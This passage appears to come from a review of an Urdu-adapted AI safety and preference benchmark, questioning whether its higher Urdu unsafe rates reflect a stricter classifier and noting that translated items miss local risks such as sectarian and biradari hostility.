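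The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. A safety classifier marked 74.1% of the English items as unsafe and 88.7% of the Urdu ones, and the paper concludes that models' safeguards break down in Urdu. But the classifier rated prompts and responses already in the benchmark, not new answers from a chatbot. Since the annotators tried to preserve each item's meaning, the higher Urdu figure may be mostly due to the classifier being stricter with Urdu text. In a check of 300 items, the classifier agreed with people 88% of the time in Urdu and 92% in English.

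Human editing of the machine translations raised DeepSeek's win rate from 26.2% to 29.3% and lowered the share of harmlessness items that the classifier marked as unsafe from 93.1% to 88.7%. A developer who relied on unedited translations would therefore attribute some translation errors to the model.

Hashmat and colleagues argue that English safety data overlooks local risks, such as hostility between religious sects or between *biradaris*, the kinship groups that shape much of Pakistani social life. Their benchmark can test only some of these risks because every item was adapted from English. Annotators can replace an American insult with a Pakistani one, but this method leaves out insults that have no English counterpart. Like M-RewardBench, the benchmark also keeps the source data's criteria for a good answer.

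To find norms that Urdu speakers don't share with English-speaking annotators, a project would need to collect questions and choices from Urdu speakers, including older people and people outside universities.
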